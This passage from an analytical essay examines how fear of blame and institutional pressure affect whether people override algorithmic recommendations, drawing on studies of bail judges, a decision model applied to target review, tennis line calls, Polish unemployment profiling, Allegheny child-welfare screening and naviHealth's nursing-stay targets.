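Judges may have changed their decisions for other reasons. The recommendation came from a law, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should do what the legislature wanted. Following it also took less effort, since judges had to give a reason only when they overrode it. And although the law contained no new information about a defendant's risk, it showed that the legislature considered a moderate risk acceptable, which may have changed judges' own view of what was reasonable. Each of these would produce the same increase in lenient bail even if judges had no fear of blame.

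An earlier evaluation by Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then declined as administrators' support for the tool waned. This pattern fits better with judges responding to pressure from administrators than with judges mainly seeking protection from blame, because the law still gave them the same excuse when their use declined.

Even if Albright's explanation is right, it concerns the protection judges get from following a recommendation, not a penalty for overriding one. Kentucky's law only recommended leniency, so a judge who overrode the recommendation required money bail. If the defendant then stayed in jail, nobody could find out that this had been a mistake. Judges were therefore almost never in a position to be seen making a bad override.

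Albright's evidence for the penalty is anecdotal. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail went on to kill, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment. A school therapist asked about a tool that flags students at risk of suicide could not imagine being told that someone was high risk and "just going to let them go". These anecdotes show that the fear of blame exists, and the Milwaukee case shows that critics do use an assessment against officials. But a killing after release on low bail would probably have caused an outcry even without an assessment.

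The Kentucky result also seems to conflict with the survey, in which following an algorithm gave the judge no protection. But the respondents read about "a computer algorithm designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts", and nothing indicated that the law required the judge to consider it. A Kentucky judge could say that the state's elected legislature had recommended release. New York judges have used this sort of defence during bail reform, telling courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

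### How judges talk about the scores

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts.

The judges openly feared the news media. One described the "worst nightmare" of releasing someone who then hurts another person, and said such stories on the news "could have been any of us". Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would put them in it tomorrow. They saw no comparable danger in being too harsh. Esthappan concludes that judges can suffer politically for overriding a score to release someone, but not for overriding it to detain someone.

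Hearings often opened with a statement that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the judge's decisions. Judges cited a score when it supported what they wanted to do, and otherwise said "despite" the score and gave a brief reason. One judge interrupted a defence lawyer who was arguing for release on the basis of a low score, and ordered detention because the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine. She also routinely dismissed high scores that she thought exaggerated the danger, such as that of a 62-year-old with a long record who had been caught with a tenth of a gram of crack.

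Esthappan argues that this selective use mainly helped judges justify harsher decisions, but his evidence is more mixed. In the clearest example of a judge using a score to deflect blame, a judge he calls Hall admitted citing it to justify a release that the victim opposed. That lenient use fits Albright's explanation well. Esthappan acknowledges that his interviews don't measure how the scores affected outcomes, so they can't establish whether harsh or lenient uses were more common.

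The interviews also show that judges don't always follow the scores. A judge who can say "despite the score" is not under much pressure to follow it, at least when the override is harsher than the recommendation. The judges were afraid of releasing the wrong person, which they would have feared just as much before their courts bought the software. Evidence that they expect a penalty for overriding would have to show that they are more afraid of releasing that person against a recommendation than without one, and the published quotations don't include that comparison.

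In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, but 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. Some judges may therefore be following recommendations they don't agree with, perhaps to avoid blame or because they trust the tool's record more than their own impressions.

### How often judges override, and how well

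Judges in one large city on the US east coast overrode recommendations to detain more often than not, which suggests that they were not very afraid of doing so. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases there between 2016 and 2020. The tool recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in about 16%. Defendants it recommended detaining went free 54% of the time, and those it recommended releasing stayed in jail 12% of the time. Overall, judges overrode 18% of the recommendations.

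Nearly half of the overrides were therefore of the kind that Surden thought judges would avoid. The count is slightly too high because it includes defendants who paid money bail, and a judge who set a high amount may not have expected the defendant to pay it. Judges also responded to the tool. The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the tool's recommendation changed from release to detention. The risk score also rose from 5 to 6 at that point, so the drop may partly reflect the score itself.

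These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the fact that the court assigned cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and the behaviour of those defendants is a good guide to how the whole low-score group would have behaved. The researchers used patterns like this across 62 judges to estimate how much misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.

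The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who prefers to release more people will override the tool often, and that preference is not an error. If she ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the tool, her results will match the tool's at her own release rate. Her results will be worse only if she releases riskier defendants than the tool would have released at that rate.

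For about 90% of judges, the misconduct rate among the people they released was higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The average difference was 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone. Among those actually released, 15.9% did. The 14.7% estimate is uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way, so the judges' choices may not have been worse than chance overall, but they were hardly better.

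The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and treated the information available to it in much the same way. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, and less to race. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

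One reason to blame someone more for a failed override is that it may be a sign of poor judgment. In this court that inference would often be right, whereas the radiologist imagined earlier was usually right to override her software. But counting overrides would not identify the best judges, and a general penalty for overriding would discourage those judges along with everyone else.

### After a violent crime

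Angelova and colleagues also examined what happens after a judge is reminded how badly a release can go. They looked for cases in which the defendant had been arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while awaiting trial on an earlier charge. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the crime provides almost no information about the next people to appear in court.

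The judge's release rate fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, and was back to normal by the fourth. The drop came mostly from defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, so judges were overriding it more often to detain people. It was also concentrated among judges who performed worse than the algorithm. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants, which was not statistically significant. Misconduct among the people released didn't fall detectably, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little.

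Albright suggests that fear of blame could explain this, because a shocking crime may increase public scrutiny of lenient judges. Angelova and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that a vivid recent case comes easily to mind and makes similar crimes seem more likely. Their study's design gives this explanation some support, because hearing the case in person seems to have mattered. They compared judges who had just heard such a case with other judges in the same court over the same period. If a newspaper story had made every judge in the city nervous, the comparison group would have become harsher too, and much of the effect would have disappeared.

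The two explanations can overlap, since a judge whose colleague has just released someone who went on to kill may picture both the danger and the headlines more vividly. Either way, the reaction led judges to override the algorithm more often, because detaining someone against its advice carries no visible risk. Fear of blame pushes people towards the decision whose errors stay hidden, so it can lead them either to follow a machine's recommendation or to override it.

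### Why judges may expect more blame than the public gives

Judges say they fear public criticism, and they change their decisions when a recommendation protects them from it. Yet members of the public, when asked, hardly distinguish between a judge who followed an algorithm and one who overrode it. Several explanations could reconcile these findings.

The people whom judges worry about may not be typical of the public. A judge's career depends on prosecutors, victims' families, reporters, party officials and election opponents as well as on ordinary voters. The survey found a penalty for overriding among the people who trust experts most. Nobody has tested whether the officials who introduced a risk score, or the editors who write about it, belong to that group. If they do, a judge could face an override penalty from them that doesn't show up in a national average.

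Publicity may also matter more than how harshly each person blames the judge. Everyone in the survey read about the judge's decision, but most real decisions never reach the news. Suppose that 100 defendants commit serious crimes after their release. If their files contain no score, reporters cover 2 of the cases. If their files contain a high score, reporters cover 6, because an ignored warning makes a better story. Suppose also that readers blame all the judges they read about equally. A survey of those readers would find no override penalty, but a judge who overrides a high score would be three times as likely to be in the news.

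These numbers are invented, but they show what a survey of this kind cannot detect. A judge might also suffer nothing from most failed overrides but lose an election over one, and a cautious judge could reasonably give that one case a great deal of weight. The finding that overriding didn't affect respondents' votes is only partly reassuring, since an opponent in a real campaign would repeat the story for months and make sure voters heard about the score.

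Or judges may be mistaken. They remember notorious cases like the one in Milwaukee, and they have little reason to notice the failed overrides that nobody wrote about. They also can't see how the public would have reacted to the same crime if there had been no score, so they could easily attribute anger about a disastrous release to the override.

Professionals don't always misjudge the public in this way. Pezzo's medical students didn't, but they were estimating opinions about an ordinary diagnosis and, unlike elected judges, didn't face re-election.

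The explanations call for different remedies. If judges are mistaken about how the public responds, a court could show them. A judge who correctly expects an ignored score to attract reporters would instead need the court to defend a reasonable override after it had gone wrong. A first step towards telling these cases apart would be to give judges the drunk-driver story and ask them to predict the public's answers. Judges who predicted correctly but were still reluctant to override a score would have to be worried about something other than the average citizen's opinion.

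## How the expectation of blame changes a decision

Fear of blame can make someone follow an aid that she thinks is mistaken. Whether it does depends on how sure she is, how bad each possible error would be, and how much extra blame she expects for a failed override. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of recommendation-dependent preferences combines these three factors in one calculation.

### An extra cost for a failed override

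The model has two actions, one risky and one safe, and two states of the world, one good and one bad. For a bail judge, the risky action is to release the defendant. In the good state he would behave if released, and in the bad state he would commit a crime. The judge and the tool share some information, but each has some the other lacks. The judge may have heard the defendant's explanation, for example, while the tool draws on the records of thousands of other defendants.

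Suppose detaining someone needlessly does 1 unit of harm and releasing someone who commits a crime does 4. If the judge thinks the chance of a crime is p, the expected harm is 4p from release and 1 − p from detention. Release is the better choice when p is below 0.2.

Now suppose the tool recommends detention, and the judge expects to lose another 5 herself if she releases the defendant and he commits a crime. Her expected loss from release is now 9p, so she chooses it only when p is below 0.1. She detains every defendant with p between 0.1 and 0.2, although she believes releasing them would be better.

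Let *a* be the loss from an error made by following the aid, *b* the ordinary loss from a failed override, and *D* the extra personal loss from being blamed for that failure. A person overrides the aid only if she puts the chance that the override will fail below *a* / (*a* + *b* + *D*).

Her estimate of that chance should already take the recommendation into account, because a good tool's advice is evidence. The extra loss leads her to give the same advice more weight, by demanding more certainty before she goes against it. In the model, she and the public agree about how bad the two errors are, so this added weight only makes her decisions worse.

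The extra loss can also come from *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion leads to the same formula if people compare their results with what the recommendation would have given them. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would treat a failed override as twice as bad as it is. Evidence that people defer as the model predicts therefore does not prove that they fear blame.

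### How private information goes to waste

One of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples shows how much this deference can cost. A person and a machine each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the bad state occurs if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The machine recommends the safe action if its own number is above one half, and otherwise recommends the risky one. If the two errors are equally bad, the error rates work out as follows:

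| Who decides | Share of decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 25% |
| The machine alone | 25% |
| The person, using the recommendation well | 12.5% |
| The person, too afraid to override a "safe" recommendation | 18.75% |
| The person, too afraid to override any recommendation | 25% |

The person and the machine do better together because each has information the other lacks. If the person never overrides the machine, her own number has no effect on the decision, and the pair does no better than the machine alone.

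The result can be worse than having no aid. If a doctor is right 90% of the time on her own and her software is right 70% of the time, a penalty that makes her always follow it would triple her error rate, from 10% to 30%.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the machine give no recommendation in uncertain cases. The person then has nothing to override, so she avoids the extra loss and uses her own information. In the example, if the machine gives no recommendation whenever its number is between one quarter and three quarters, the error rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, even if the person never overrides the recommendations she does receive. A person who received a recommendation in every case and had no fear of overriding it would have the same error rate.

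Withholding a recommendation works only if people don't treat its absence as advice. A radiologist would probably take the absence of a flag as an all-clear, so her software would need a separate message for "no recommendation". The designer also needs a record of decisions people made without the aid, to know where they do well on their own.

Some experimental evidence supports designing recommendations around the people who use them. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked people to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions each, and randomly varied the algorithm that advised them. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would take its advice only when they were unsure. People using it did better than people with no advice, and better than the best algorithm did alone. But the experiment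 varied the recommendations, not the blame for overriding them, so it doesn't show that withholding a recommendation reduces the effect of blame.

### A nominated target

The same calculation applies to an analyst reviewing a target nomination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrongful strike carries a loss of 4 and a missed target a loss of 1, and let *q* be the analyst's estimate of the probability that the target is valid. Approving the nomination has an expected loss of 4(1 − *q*). Rejecting it has an expected loss of *q*, plus *Dq* if she expects an extra penalty of *D* for rejecting a valid target. She therefore rejects the nomination when *q* is below 4 / (5 + *D*).

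With no penalty, she rejects any nomination she thinks is less than 80% likely to be valid. If *D* is 3, she rejects only those below 50%. She then approves every nomination between 50% and 80%, all of which she should reject.

If ten nominations each have a 60% chance of being valid, approving them all leads on average to four wrongful strikes, for a total loss of 16. Rejecting them all leads on average to six missed targets, for a loss of 6. But the penalty raises the analyst's own loss from rejecting them to 24, so she approves them.

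A shielding effect can produce the same threshold without any override penalty. If the analyst expects to bear only 1 of the 4 points for a wrongful strike because the machine nominated the target, her expected points are 1 − *q* for approving and *q* for rejecting, so her threshold is again 50%.

A lower threshold changes few decisions if nearly all the nominations are above 95%. The calculation assumes that the analyst has enough time and information to form her own view, so it doesn't apply to an analyst who approves whatever appears on the screen.

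### Errors that nobody notices

An analyst worried about blame may also consider how likely each error is to be noticed. If she cares only about errors that somebody notices, she multiplies the weight she gives each error by its chance of being noticed. If *w* is that chance for a wrongful strike and *m* for a missed target, she rejects a nomination when *q* is below 4*w* / (4*w* + (1 + *D*)*m*).

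A less cynical analyst cares about all the harm she causes, but expects the extra penalty only if somebody notices the missed target. Her threshold is 4 / (5 + *Dm*). These are the thresholds for both analysts when *D* is 3:

| Wrongful strikes noticed | Missed targets noticed | Cares only about noticed errors | Cares about all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | Half | 0.33 | 0.62 |
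| Half | A tenth | 0.83 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the first analyst approves nominations that she thinks are probably invalid. In the third, the deterrent is gone, and she is slightly too ready to reject. The pressure on her to approve disappears when wrongful strikes are 1 + *D* times (here, four times) as likely to be noticed as missed targets.

The second analyst's threshold never rises above 0.8, because she gives full weight to a wrongful strike whether or not anyone finds out. Missed targets that stay hidden weaken the deterrent for her but don't reverse it. Which row is closer to reality depends on which errors come to light in war.

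### Answering for accuracy

In the model, people who have to answer for their errors don't necessarily defer more. If both errors become twice as bad, the analyst's threshold stays at 80%, because it depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, but she has more reason to check.

Suppose she thinks a target is 90% likely to be valid, so approving it has an expected loss of 0.4. A further check would settle the question, but she counts the effort as a loss of 0.1. If she bears a tenth of the loss from her errors, the check saves her 0.04 and she skips it, but if she bears half, it saves her 0.2 and she does it.

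Experiments on automation bias broadly agree with this. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues found less of this bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found fewer automation bias errors when people had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or their overall performance. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the 2000 experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

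The experiment closest to target review is *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless they were held accountable for their performance. If the students were split evenly, each of the four groups had only 13, and students in a simulation have much less to lose than military analysts.

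Professionals may be harder to influence. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots might do both for other reasons.

The auditors who relied more on an aid under the threat of a lawsuit seem to contradict these results. The reason may be that the two groups were accountable for different things. A pilot who is accountable for accuracy gains nothing by agreeing with the computer when it is wrong. The auditors, however, thought that having relied on the aid would help them in court, so the threat gave them a reason to defer to it as well as a reason to be careful.

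The psychologist Philip Tetlock drew a similar distinction in an interview with Government Executive (2017). He said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps when people know before deciding that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Otherwise they may cope by adopting other people's judgment. An analyst who thinks her commander favours the system might adopt that view.

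### Answering for the process or the result

People may expect their organisation to hold them accountable for how they make a decision (*process accountability*), for how it turns out (*outcome accountability*), or for both.

Process accountability, which judges analysts on how they decide rather than on the outcome, can remove the override penalty only if the organisation accepts a well-reasoned override as good process. An analyst with good reasons for rejecting a nomination would then not be blamed if the target proved valid. But if the approved process is to accept the system's nominations, every override counts against her, including those that prove correct.

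McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a variation on their model in which every rejection carries a fixed penalty, whether or not it was correct. In the target example, a fixed penalty of 1.5 lowers the threshold to 50%, just as a penalty of 3 for only incorrect rejections does. But if the analyst is certain that the target is invalid, a penalty for incorrect rejections has no effect on her decision, while a large enough fixed penalty would make her approve a strike she knows to be wrong. Even requiring a demanding form or a supervisor's signature for each rejection acts as a small fixed penalty.

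*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes the two dangers as sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. Which danger is greater depends on how well the rules suit the task, and this may be why research has not found either process or outcome accountability to be better in all cases. In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in simple tasks, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others.

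*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2023) found no benefit from having to justify one's judgment process. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) found long-term benefits from outcome accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than 1,000 participants. According to the 2017 paper, earlier studies mostly used stable tasks, in which following best practice fairly reliably produces good results.

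Target review seems more like the complex and uncertain tasks, so asking analysts to justify their methods may not make them more accurate. It could still make them more willing to override the machine, but these studies measured the quality of people's judgments and didn't test this.

Forecasters in a tournament also learn how every question turned out, and an error counts equally against them no matter who else made it. An army that learns about only some of its errors can't reproduce those conditions just by judging its analysts on results.

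### Tennis umpires and public correction

Tennis provides evidence from professional officials whose errors a machine can expose. In 2006, professional tournaments began letting players challenge line calls. After a challenge, Hawk-Eye, a camera system accurate to within a few millimetres, showed on a large screen where the ball had landed, and any wrong call was publicly overturned. The officials made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so they had no recommendation to follow.

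In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 109 men's tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. They could check every close call because Hawk-Eye had recorded where the balls landed in both periods.

Officials became more inclined to call close balls in. When a ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the chance that they wrongly called it in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. When it landed up to 20 mm inside, the chance that they wrongly called it out fell by 4.1 points. Taken alone, the second change could easily be due to chance, but the overall shift towards "in" was statistically significant. That shift was smaller and no longer significant when the researchers compared only tournaments with matches from both periods.

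The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call causes more trouble. If an official wrongly calls a ball "in" during a rally, the correction settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue about that too. Calls within a match fit this explanation. Officials became less likely to repeat a mistake after it was publicly corrected, especially if it was a wrong "out" call.

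Among balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls and 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. The officials therefore shifted towards wrong "in" calls even though these were more likely to be exposed, apparently because exposure was less unpleasant for that mistake. An analyst deciding about a target may likewise care more about what happens after an error is exposed than about how often errors are exposed.

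Total errors did not increase. For every 100 calls within 100 mm of the line, wrong "in" calls rose from 5.6 to 6.2 and wrong "out" calls fell from 8.3 to 6.3. That is an improvement if the two mistakes are equally bad, but if a wrong "in" call were four times as bad, the officials' initial mistakes would have done about as much harm as before. An organisation that counts only total errors could miss a similar shift towards wrongful strikes.

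Tournaments didn't adopt the system at random, and the data don't identify individual umpires, so other changes may have contributed. Almog and colleagues also expect the findings to apply best to machines that are almost always right. A professional corrected by a less reliable machine could reasonably dispute the correction.

### When discouraging overrides could help

A penalty that stops people from overriding an aid could be useful if they usually make matters worse by doing so, and there is substantial evidence for this concern. About 90% of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm they were overriding. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles, which found that people assisted by an algorithm beat both the algorithm alone and unassisted people in only 16. They also cite a meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than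 the better of the two alone, especially in decision tasks.

People can also do better with a flawed aid than with none. In a simulated flight task described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, students with an automated aid handled an average of 88.7 out of 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for students without one. The aided students did better even though they followed an average of 3.9 of the aid's 6 wrong instructions.

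McLaughlin and Spiess accept that the extra loss can improve decisions if the person's own priorities are wrong. An analyst who cares too little about missed targets will reject too many nominations, and an override penalty would push her towards the right threshold. The penalty could also correct a consistent misjudgment. If targets that she rates as 60% likely to be valid are valid 85% of the time, she should approve them, and a penalty of 3 would make her do so.

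A penalty also discourages an analyst's least confident overrides first, because she will still reject a nomination when she is nearly certain it is wrong. If her confidence is a good guide to her accuracy, the remaining overrides will be the ones most likely to be right. But an overconfident analyst would keep making bad overrides, while a more careful colleague would give up some good ones.

However, a low success rate does not by itself justify penalising overrides. If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed target, the analyst should reject a nomination that is 70% likely to be valid. Out of ten such overrides, seven will miss a valid target, causing 7 units of harm, and three will prevent wrongful strikes that would have caused 12. An organisation that judges overrides only by how often they fail would discourage them and make its results worse.

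The comparisons between people and algorithms also don't show that overrides are always the problem. People can do worse than an algorithm by rejecting its good advice, but they can also do worse than they would have alone by accepting its bad advice. A penalty for overriding makes people reject less good advice and accept more bad advice.

In Skitka's flight task, some students followed the computer's wrong instructions even though they knew their instruments were always accurate. In separate scenarios that presented the computer's advice and the instrument readings together, people showed no general preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the flight task had failed to check their instruments, and an override penalty would have given them even less reason to look.

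## How an adopted system gains authority over its users

An organisation can discourage overrides without announcing a penalty for them. Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline uses a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and the software now preselects a decision for some high and low scores. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, staff see "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7, it preselects no investigation. Supervisors can change either selection, and the county says they regularly do, but overriding the software takes a step that accepting its selection doesn't.

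A system gains institutional authority when an organisation adopts it, largely because adoption makes its recommendation the default, so people who disagree have to explain themselves and people who agree don't. This authority has little to do with accuracy. A hospital could build a mediocre program into every patient's record but leave an excellent one optional, so that doctors could ignore the excellent one without explaining why. Courts can add to a system's authority by treating a firm's own decision aid as the standard for careful work, as some American judges did with auditors.

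### A flawed system that counsellors rarely overrode

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their supposed employment potential. The program scored the answers to 24 questions, eight taken from existing records and 16 entered by a counsellor after an interview. About a third of people ended up in the lowest profile, which shut them out of nearly all the regular help, and they had no right of appeal.

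Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska). Many clearly knew about the option, because 49.3% had used it at least once.

The program's quality doesn't explain why they used it so rarely. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the program failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis.

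The software gave counsellors reasons to leave the profile alone. Accepting it required no explanation, but anyone who changed it had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. Counsellors also saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered every change. The log let ministry officials monitor decisions in local job centres, which didn't answer directly to them.

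In its training materials, the ministry also told counsellors they could change a profile if an unemployed person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. Counsellors therefore had more official support for doubting the person than for doubting the formula.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give the requirement for a written justification as one reason for the low figure, but they didn't measure its effect.

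### When staff have to use the system

*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) points out that managers usually decide whether to introduce a decision aid, while the staff who use it remain responsible for the decisions. Their job may change from assessing a case to checking a computer's assessment, often without training in how to do that. The paper argues that an employer can't fairly hold people responsible for more than they have the power to decide.

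An order to use a system can require staff to run it, read the result or act on it. An order to act on the result leaves the least room for judgment. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes a US child-welfare agency that the state legally required to use an algorithm to identify foster children at risk. Because reporting was mandatory, cases flooded into a specialist team. Twelve participants, 60% of those in the study, said the team lacked the resources to handle them. One of its supervisors complained of "an influx of calls that don't need to be called". Caseworkers who referred too many children still met the requirement, and the specialist team had to deal with the extra cases.

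### A supervisor's signature

Under Allegheny County's older rules, staff needed a supervisor's signature to drop a report with a removal-risk score of 18 or more, but not to investigate one with a low score. A technical fault created an unplanned test of this rule. For more than a year after the launch in August 2016, the software miscalculated some of the inputs to the scores, so staff sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been.

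Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the software labelled as mandatory investigations. They dropped the rest, about a third, even though this required signed approval. They were somewhat more likely to override the software when it was wrong, investigating 57% of the reports it had labelled by mistake.

Wrongly labelling these reports may still have had an effect. Before the county introduced the tool, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have scored 18 or more, and about 45% of all reports. The wrongly labelled reports should have scored below 18, yet staff investigated them about as often as they had investigated the high-scoring reports before the tool. But most of the miscalculations were small, so many of these reports may have been only just below the threshold. It is also impossible to tell whether the label persuaded staff or the signature deterred them, since both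 applied to the same reports.

Staff needed no signature to correct scores that were too low, and they corrected them well. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When scores were too high, staff showed a clear tendency to correct them only in the top group, which included the reports that needed a signature. If the signature had been the main obstacle, they should have corrected least in that group. Perhaps they read those files more carefully because they might have to defend their decisions.

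Staff could catch the errors because they still had the original records and the caller's account. Many had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched and interviewed nine call screeners, who take the calls and make a recommendation, and four supervisors, who make the final decision. Staff overrode one score that seemed high because the system had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In other cases, staff thought separated parents had raised the score by repeatedly reporting each other.

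In Allegheny, the supervisor who had to approve an override was likely to understand the reasons for it. Staff shared an open office and talked about puzzling scores. One supervisor described colleagues discussing a score of 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it. Needing approval is less of an obstacle when the supervisor knows the case and may share the doubt.

Kawakami and colleagues nonetheless found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how much staff relied on the tool, separately from how much they trusted it. The county had also told staff very little about how the tool worked, because administrators feared that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. This secrecy is a problem if staff must justify an override, because a call screener who doesn't know what went into a score of 19 can't explain what the software got wrong, even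 if she can say that the family seems safe.

### Keeping to the predicted date

NaviHealth manages nursing-home care for American health insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with 6 million others in a database and predicts how long the patient will need to stay. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe how managers made this prediction more like an instruction after UnitedHealth Group bought the company in 2020.

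Case managers at naviHealth, many of them trained therapists, ran the algorithm and then either pressed for more care or recommended that payment stop. A company physician made the final decision. Internal documents set a target for the case managers. In 2022, their patients' total days in nursing homes had to stay within 3% of the total that the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 within 1%. If the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay for 101. (The change may have been smaller than it looks. The 2023 target included patients who left early, for example to return to hospital, and the 2022 document didn't mention them.)

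The target didn't forbid any particular extension, but extending one patient's stay left less time for the others. Suppose ten patients each have a predicted stay of 17 days, and their case manager has 1.7 days to spare across all ten. If one patient needs five more days, the others have to leave a combined 3.3 days early.

According to former employees, extra days counted against case managers even if Medicare's rules justified the stay. The penalty for a correct override was therefore the same as for a mistaken one. This is the fixed penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which can make someone accept a recommendation she knows is wrong.

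UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave staff incentives to do so. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons. Former case managers said supervisors held them to the target individually.

This disagreement matters because a target that is reasonable for a whole company can be unreasonable for one person. Suppose the algorithm's predictions are exactly right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days. A case manager with 27 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, would exceed the 1% limit about 46% of the time by chance alone. Even with 500 patients in a year, she would exceed it about a third of the time. Across 100,000 patients, chance would make almost no difference.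 A case manager who had to meet the target personally could reliably do so only by getting patients out sooner than the algorithm predicted.

### Discipline

Managers at naviHealth asked whether employees who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining, according to Ross and Herman. Former case managers said they could lose their jobs for missing the target. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals that included length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so the target may not have been the only reason. These accounts come from a handful of former employees, but the documents support what they said about the target, and the company didn't dispute that it existed.

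Staff faced discipline for keeping patients longer than predicted, whether or not the override turned out badly. The company tracked these extensions in its monthly figures, but a premature discharge might not be recorded anywhere, and staff often didn't learn what happened to patients who left on time.

Managers seem to have treated even appeals as problems rather than as signs that a denial might have been a mistake. When a patient appealed, the stay usually grew by several days, and managers wanted to know what had gone wrong. Federal records show that insurers or independent reviewers eventually reversed most denials of skilled nursing care.

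An override at naviHealth also needed approval from a physician who might know little about the case. In 2021, employees complained that the company was cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, although staff had clearly marked them as not ready to leave. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A case manager could give a good reason for an override, be refused, and have the attempt held against her, whereas staff in Allegheny could explain their doubts to a supervisor in the same office.

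Several former employees thought the algorithm was useful and said the problem was how the company applied it. The same software would have had much less authority without a target attached to it.

### What a low override rate shows

Staff who almost never override a system may be afraid to, but they may also agree with it, have no time to think, or be using a very good system. The override rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't show how often people disagreed at first and then gave in.

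The Polish rate of 0.58% could mean that counsellors disagreed with 0.58% of the profiles and changed all of those, or that they disagreed with 20% and gave in 97% of the time.

Lack of time is a serious alternative to fear as an explanation of the Polish case. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. One office, which had to process everyone on its books, interviewed 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each. Across the country, the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. A counsellor working at that speed may not have had an opinion of her own to weigh against the computer's result.

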